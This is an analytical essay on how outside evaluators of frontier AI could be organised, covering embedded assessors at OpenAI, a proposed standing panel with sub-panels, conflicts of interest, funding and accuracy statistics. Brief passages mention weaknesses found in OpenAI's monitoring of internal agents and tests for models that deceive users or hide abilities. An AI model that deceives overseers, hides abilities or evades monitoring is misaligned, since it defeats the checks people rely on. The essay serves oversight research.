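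### Outside assessors at OpenAI

METR and Redwood also worked together for three weeks at OpenAI, examining the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Their findings apply to that system as it was on 21 July and earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. If the terms had included a return visit, the evaluators could have checked the fixes.

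A joint exercise like this combines two teams' skills, but it produces one finding, so neither team's work is a check on the other's. Separate searches would be less efficient, but they would reveal more about what remains undiscovered. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses and another finds eight, including four of the first team's ten. If the second team also found 40 per cent of all weaknesses, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If both teams tend to find the obvious ones, more than six remain. Had the teams worked together from the start, they might have found the same 14, but there would be no separate results to compare and so no way to make this estimate.

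In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who use them, and METR mainly tests how much models can do without help. Goodfire studies the internal workings of neural networks, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. If each works within its speciality, OpenAI will get a broader examination than any one of them could provide, but each finding will usually come from only one assessor.

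The four could check one another on questions that more than one of them can test. For example, if Apollo Research concluded from a model's behaviour that it was hiding an ability, Goodfire could look for signs of that ability inside the model. Agreement between different methods would be stronger evidence than agreement between two teams running similar tests. This kind of check would require OpenAI to give both assessors the same version of the model and let them compare results or publish them separately. Without such terms, the four amount to separate consultations on four different questions, and only OpenAI would see how the answers relate.

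### Several teams testing one model

The international network of AI safety institutes has several teams test the same model. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in different languages, and the tendency to make up facts when answering from a given text. Later rounds covered more languages and AI agents. The institutes aimed to improve and align their methods as well as to learn about the models.

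Differences in method can easily affect results more than differences between models. Suppose a model completes a type of task in one attempt out of five. A team that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of 20 per cent, while a team that allows ten independent attempts and counts the best will report 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Neither team has made a mistake, but a regulator who saw only the percentages might conclude that the experts disagreed about the model.

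Two teams' results can differ by chance even when they use the same method. If the true success rate is 20 per cent and each team runs 60 tasks, their results will differ by more than about 14 percentage points one time in 20. Before treating such a gap as a dispute, the teams should repeat the test on the same tasks with the same settings. If the gap disappears, it was due to chance or to the choice of tasks. They can then change one setting at a time to measure how much each affects the result.

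Two teams could have followed the same procedure with Anthropic's test scores, each fitting a trend to identical data without seeing the other's work. They could then have exchanged assumptions to learn which ones moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. METR already knew which assumptions mattered because it had explored the alternatives itself, but a second team would have shown whether people who had not chosen the original method would also have settled near 1.9.

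## The case for and against a standing panel of AI evaluators

In 2026 each evaluator negotiated its own terms with each developer, and readers had to work out for themselves why the reports differed. A standing panel, which keeps its members and rules from one question to the next, could examine a series of disputed claims and publish a finding on each. The main proposals for organising AI evaluators include many elements of such a panel but do not propose one.

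### Proposals since 2023

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a body whose members would include AI developers and outside evaluators. They listed six outside evaluators, without claiming the list was complete. They worried that these evaluators lacked variety and independence, and focused on extreme risks while neglecting others.

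A central consortium would also simplify communication. If five developers, six evaluators and four regulators each dealt with every organisation in the other two groups, they would need 74 relationships (5 × 6 + 5 × 4 + 6 × 4). If they each dealt only with the consortium, they would need 15. But even if the consortium divided the testing efficiently, it might not explain why two results conflicted.

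Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend a system of private auditors with access to confidential information. They rank audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only particular systems. At level 2, auditors see more confidential evidence and assess the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

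Brundage and his co-authors also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several auditors could form a consortium when no single one has all the necessary expertise. Its members would probably contribute different skills to one audit rather than judge the same evidence independently. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from the plan.

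According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio used to report its working conditions. AEF-1 includes a checklist and sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. For example, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest.

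More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's senior staff, protection from retaliation, and freedom to publish, subject to time-limited redactions for a short list of reasons. They also want each company to embed several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees.

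This last condition describes separate consultation, with better publication than is usual now. Two evaluators could examine the same model, reach different conclusions and explain why, without having to merge them into one finding. That preserves both views, but a regulator would still have to decide what to believe. A standing panel could then take over, using the separate reports as evidence.

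### What a lasting body could add

Evaluators who stay for years can notice things a visitor would miss. They know how a company calculated its test scores last time, and they can return to check whether it has fixed a fault. By contrast, the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

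Apollo Research gives two further reasons for regular outside review. A third party can read a developer's confidential material and publish only its conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible. If such reviews become normal practice, the third party can also build expertise that no single developer would maintain, and spread the cost over several developers.

However, a panel does not gain access just by being permanent. The EU's standing panel cannot request a company's documents unless the AI Office agrees. In the United States, access depends on what developers offer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access CEO Sam Altman had promised in September. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all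 the bargaining power and that only a legal mandate would change this.

Even an evaluator with a right to documents needs people who will explain them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. A standing panel would need a protected way for staff to contact it and a right of access that a company could not cancel after an unwelcome finding.

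A clearer benefit of a standing panel is that it protects against developers choosing lenient assessors. Suppose ten honest evaluators estimate the chance of a dangerous failure at 20 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If their estimates are normally distributed, a developer that knew their leanings and chose the most lenient could expect an estimate of about 12 per cent, without bribing or pressuring anyone. With only four evaluators to choose from, it could expect about 15 per cent.

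A developer can also influence the result after choosing an assessor. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team speaks to. A panel prevents both problems only if someone other than the developer appoints its members and the panel decides whom to interview, though the appointing body may have its own leanings. Drawing lots among accredited evaluators would give much of the same protection without a panel.

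A standing panel could also build a track record. An ad hoc panel usually disbands before anyone knows whether it was right, so the next convener cannot use its members' scores. A member who served for four years on a panel issuing 20 findings a year would have up to 80 scored forecasts. As with seed questions, these would be much better evidence of how well the member forecasts test results than of how well they estimate the risk of catastrophe.

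Evaluators already have some common methods. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out steps for automated tests, in which a program or model marks the answers. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance excludes tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, and many of the disputes a panel would hear are about these subjects.

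A panel could fill some of that gap by requiring every report it receives to state the number of attempts, the testing time and the software tools used. It should be more careful about requiring everyone to use the same test, because all the results would then share that test's faults.

A standing panel would be faster because it would do much of the preparation in advance. Suppose that choosing experts, checking for conflicts of interest, signing confidentiality agreements and arranging secure access takes six weeks, and judging the evidence takes eight. An ad hoc panel would need 14 weeks and a standing one eight. That is a useful saving, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. A standing panel could at best issue a preliminary note in that time.

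Models also change after a panel has judged them. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. For example, a panel could find that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being able to complete a certain kind of attack, and the finding would hold until the developer retrained the model or gave it new tools. A standing panel could then reconsider the question without new appointments.

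### Two American precedents

The United States has long had standing technical bodies in two other fields where failures can kill many people. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission independent advice on the safety of nuclear plants. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, including every civil aviation accident in the country.

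| | Reactor committee | Transportation board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 15 part-time specialists, with four-year terms | Five full-time members, with five-year terms and no more than three from one party |
| Who appoints them | The NRC, which the committee advises | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Access | Applicants' safety documents and the NRC staff's analyses, with closed sessions for confidential material | Accident sites, wreckage and records, with the power to issue subpoenas |
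| Powers | Advice only | Recommendations only, but the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days |
| Dissent | Members can attach comments to the committee's letters | Members can file statements, which the board prints with its report |

The reactor committee's early history shows why publication matters. In 1956 it told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that it did not have enough information to be sure that a fast reactor planned near Detroit could operate there without danger to the public. The commission approved construction anyway and at first withheld the committee's letter. In 1957 Congress made the committee permanent by law and required its reports on licence applications to be public, except for classified material. The NRC can still issue a licence against the committee's advice, but the public can now read that advice.

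An AI panel with the same rule could be useful even without the power to block a release. If it put the chance of a dangerous capability at 60 per cent and the developer released the model anyway, the developer would have to explain its decision to customers, insurers and legislators who had read the finding.

The transportation board shows how to use the knowledge of interested parties. It invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to send technical specialists, who help gather the facts, and it excludes lawyers and insurers. The parties can propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and the board votes on it. An AI panel investigating an incident could similarly ask the developer's engineers to explain their logs but leave the analysis to its own staff.

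Air crash investigators can collect the wreckage themselves, but most of the evidence about an AI incident is on the developer's computers. A right to demand documents would be of little use if the developer had already deleted them. An AI panel would therefore need the power to order a developer to preserve its logs and the version of the model involved from the day of the incident.

Neither precedent suggests that such a body would be fast. The transportation board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month but takes one to two years to finish a major investigation. It decides by majority vote, so the need for consensus cannot explain most of the delay. Gathering and analysing evidence itself takes time. After two years, an AI system under investigation might no longer be in use, though the findings could still reveal a fault in how its developer works.

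The two bodies also show that being established by law gives limited protection from politics. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the reactor committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. That month he also removed the transportation board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before the end of his term. A government that wanted AI developers to move faster could treat an AI panel the same way.

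Both bodies are well respected, but that doesn't show that their judgments are accurate. Nobody has given the same reactor applications to the standing committee and to a series of ad hoc panels and compared the results. The precedents are therefore better evidence about how to give a panel access and protect dissent than about whether making a panel permanent improves its judgment.

### A small and connected pool

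The same few people would probably fill many of the seats on an AI panel. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the connections among AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among all three. He mainly questions whether the public can regard such evaluators as independent, whatever their intentions.

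He does not show that these connections changed any finding. METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic, which is some evidence that an evaluator with such ties can still be frank. But honest evaluators can still make the same mistakes. Many entered the field because they worry about catastrophic risks from AI, which may lead them to read ambiguous evidence as alarming. Friendship with a developer's staff may have the opposite effect, and the two biases could cancel out on some questions but not others.

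Years of working together could make the errors of a standing panel's members more correlated. By the formula for correlated errors, ten members whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth about 2.7 independent experts. At a correlation of 0.6, they would be worth only about 1.6. A standing panel could also repeat the same mistake in all 20 of a year's findings, whereas ad hoc panels with different members might make different mistakes.

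Reserving some seats for outsiders would help more than adding members of the usual kind. Suppose three of the ten members are replaced by statisticians or safety engineers from other industries, whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's. If the other seven members' errors still correlate at 0.6, the panel is equivalent to 2.8 independent experts instead of 1.6. Even if the outsiders' error variance is twice that of the others, the figure is about 2.6. Real outsiders would share some errors with the rest, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still justify the time they would need to learn the subject. Staggered fixed terms would also bring in new people without losing the panel's experience.

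The evaluators' use of AI adds another source of shared error. If two teams give the same logs to the same AI model for a first reading, both may miss whatever the model misses. A panel should therefore record which models its staff used and have people read a random sample of the original material.

### Conflicts of interest and money

AEF-1 relies mainly on disclosure, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in its checklist. One checklist question covers whether any staff on an evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. It misses people who recently left the developer, finished consulting for it or have a job offer from it. METR could therefore correctly answer "no" for its assessment of Anthropic, despite one team member's job discussions with the company. METR disclosed those discussions elsewhere, but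 an evaluator that did only what the checklist required might not have.

Other fields have stricter rules that a panel could copy. The scientific journal *PNAS* requires authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. Two American heart associations go further and restrict who can vote on their medical guidelines. A panelist with ties to a company whose product competes with one being considered can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

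A rule about competitors would matter in AI, where a few companies invest in and work with many of the others. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. As Bak-Coleman explains, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement. It is hard to predict how such a tie would influence an evaluator, since a rival might want a harsh report or might prefer lenient standards because it will face the same tests.

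The heart associations' rule would suit an AI panel better than excluding everyone with a tie in the past four years, because the field is so small. People with recent ties could take part as resource experts do in a seismic study, and the panel would combine only the other members' estimates.

A standing panel also needs funding. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC. A developer that pays its own evaluator can refuse to renew the contract. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Charitable funding avoids this direct dependence, but some donors own shares in AI companies.

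Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent non-profit organisation, that would select and pay the assessors so that no company paid its own. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their figures, that would be about $10 million to $50 million each for companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Assessors would move to another company after a set period.

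The fund would weaken the link between any one finding and any one payment, but companies would still supply most of the money. If the fund were voluntary and one company contributed half of it, its threat to leave would be serious. A compulsory levy would remove this threat but give legislators influence over the budget. Setting the budget for several years at a time would reduce that influence.

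Moving assessors between companies also conflicts with lasting access, because it removes people just as they have learned where the important data are. This is an argument for a standing panel, which could rotate its members while keeping its staff and archive. New members could then read what the previous team had asked for and what the developer had refused.

### How one panel could displace rival views

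An official finding can crowd out other views even if the panel does nothing to suppress them. A developer that has already given the panel access may refuse it to anyone else. Donors may conclude that no other evaluators are needed, and journalists may report only the panel's number because it is official. After a few years, there might be no other group left with the skills and access to notice if the panel was wrong.

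The conditions in the forum's letter would guard against this if they still applied once a panel existed. A developer could be required to give at least two outside evaluators the same access as the panel, and the panel could be required to print their estimates beside its own. If the panel estimated that a company's research had sped up by a factor of 1.9 and an outside team estimated 1.4, readers would see both figures and the panel's explanation of the difference.

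A panel that had to agree on one text could leave out disagreements among its own members too, and drafting could be slow. It can avoid most of these problems by requiring members to agree only on the question, the evidence they received and the rule for combining their separate estimates.

### A design with two sub-panels

Suppose a new model has completed 12 of 40 difficult hacking tasks without help, and experts disagree about whether it could do much better. The panel is asked whether a skilled team with eight more weeks could get it to complete at least 20 of them. The staff randomly assign ten members to two sub-panels of five, and the members answer as follows.

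1. In week 1, four staff settle the wording of the question, publish the rule for combining the answers and check the members' interests.
2. In week 2, the staff divide the evidence into a public file and a confidential one. If a member of either sub-panel later asks the developer a question, both sub-panels receive the answer.
3. In weeks 3 and 4, members work alone. Each reads the public file and records a probability, then reads the confidential file and records another.
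4. In week 5, the sub-panels meet separately. Members present evidence before giving opinions, in a speaking order that changes from session to session. They then record their final probabilities in private.
5. In week 6, each sub-panel reads the other's reasons. The final probabilities stay as they are, but members can add comments and dissents.
6. In weeks 7 and 8, the developer corrects factual errors and requests redactions, and the panel publishes its finding.

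The table shows possible results, with each figure the mean of the members' answers.

| | Public evidence only | All the evidence | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-panel 1 | 35% | 53% | 66% |
| Sub-panel 2 | 33% | 47% | 40% |
| All ten members | 34% | 50% | 53% |

In this example, the two sub-panels of five were six percentage points apart before discussion and 26 apart afterwards, much as separate grant panels have sometimes diverged. The first sub-panel's final answers are 55, 60, 65, 70 and 80 per cent, with a mean of 66, and the second's are 25, 30, 35, 40 and 70 per cent, with a mean of 40. A single panel of five would have published either 66 or 40 per cent, depending on who sat on it. The full panel would publish a combined estimate of 53 per cent, along with both sub-panels' means and all ten final answers.

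The reasons may be more useful than the combined figure. Perhaps the first sub-panel noticed that the model often failed because it ran out of time, and the second noticed that most of its successes were on tasks similar to published examples. The regulator could then order two short tests, one with a longer time limit and one with entirely new tasks. The member of the second sub-panel who answered 70 per cent would write a dissent, which might show that they had also noticed the time limit but failed to persuade the others.

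The first two columns show that the confidential evidence raised the average from 34 to 50 per cent, so a reader with only the public evidence should expect the full evidence to be more worrying. Publishing this difference reveals little about the developer's methods. The panel would also list each kind of material it withheld, who asked for it to be withheld and why, and whether the finding depended on it.

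Some material should stay confidential permanently. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues, in an article that UK AISI summarises, that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. For commercial secrets, the panel could set a date on which each redaction expires unless the developer justifies it again.

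### The cost in people and weeks

The four staff would work for all eight weeks, or 32 person-weeks. Each of the ten members would spend two weeks reading, one week in meetings and half a week on comments and checking the text, or 35 person-weeks in total. One finding would take 67 person-weeks, compared with about 28 for METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. The second sub-panel accounts for 17.5 of the 67, so about a quarter of the work would go to seeing whether another group would reach the same answer.

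These figures assume that the evidence already exists. New tests would cost extra, and so would the time of the developer's engineers.

Twenty findings a year would take 1,340 person-weeks, or about 30 people working full-time for 45 weeks. If each person cost $400,000 a year with overheads, the panel would need $12 million, which is near the bottom of the range that Koivula and Tlaie expect from a single company. Recruiting would be harder than raising the money, because the members' share of the work alone is equivalent to about 16 full-time experts, and many of the best candidates already work for developers or for the evaluators whose reports the panel would judge.

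The panel could reserve the full design for the four most disputed questions each year. For each of the other 16, five members could spend a week reading the evidence and exchanging written reasons, and two staff could work for three weeks. Each of these 16 findings would take 11 person-weeks, bringing the year's total for all 20 to 444, or about ten full-time people. Members would still record private estimates before and after seeing one another's reasons, so the organisers could score every finding.

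### Testing whether the panel improves accuracy

The members' first private answers to the full evidence amount to a separate consultation of the same experts. Whenever a question resolves, an organiser can compare the mean of those answers with the panel's final figure. In the example, the first mean was 50 per cent and the final figure was 53. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.221 if the team got the model to complete 20 tasks, and worsened to 0.281 if it did not. One question is therefore almost no evidence of which method is more accurate, because a single outcome determines which figure scores better.

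Over many questions, these differences have an average, which is the panel's real gain or loss, and a standard deviation, which measures how much they vary from one question to the next. The number of questions needed to detect a gain is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (gain)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent, so a test of this size would detect a real gain four times out of five. For a standard deviation of 0.15, the formula gives the following results.

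| True gain in Brier score | Resolved questions needed | Years at 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 71 | 3.6 |
| 0.03 | about 196 | 10 |
| 0.02 | about 441 | 22 |

The middle row shows a gain of 0.03, the average that Wintle and colleagues found from discussion in their replication study. A panel that issued 20 findings a year would need a decade to show a gain of that size even if every finding resolved immediately, and two decades if only half ever resolved. By then most of its members would have left, and the models would be very different.

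The panel could speed this up by attaching ten short forecasts to every finding, such as a model's score on a new test three months later. That would give 200 questions a year, but the ten in each set would tend to succeed or fail together. If the differences within a set correlate at 0.2, the 200 questions are equivalent to about 71 independent ones (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). The panel could then detect a gain of 0.05 in about a year, a gain of 0.03 in just under three, and a gain of 0.02 in about six, plus the time for the last answers to arrive.

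Comparing panel members' first and final answers cannot show whether discussion changed their minds or whether they would have changed them anyway after more thought. To test this, the members of one sub-panel could reconsider their answers individually while the other sub-panel met, for a random half of the questions that get the full design. The organiser would also need to poll some experts outside the panel on the same evidence, to learn whether standing members do better than experts a regulator could have consulted separately.

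Legislators should decide in advance what they would do with an unclear result. Even after 71 independent questions, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gain would be about ±0.035. A measured gain of zero would make a large benefit unlikely, but the panel could still be slightly better or worse than a poll.

The gap between the sub-panels would give an earlier warning, because it can be measured without knowing the right answer. If discussion moved the sub-panels further apart on most of the first year's full findings, the panel could stop holding meetings and exchange written reasons instead. A shrinking gap would be less conclusive, since both sub-panels might be moving towards the same mistake.
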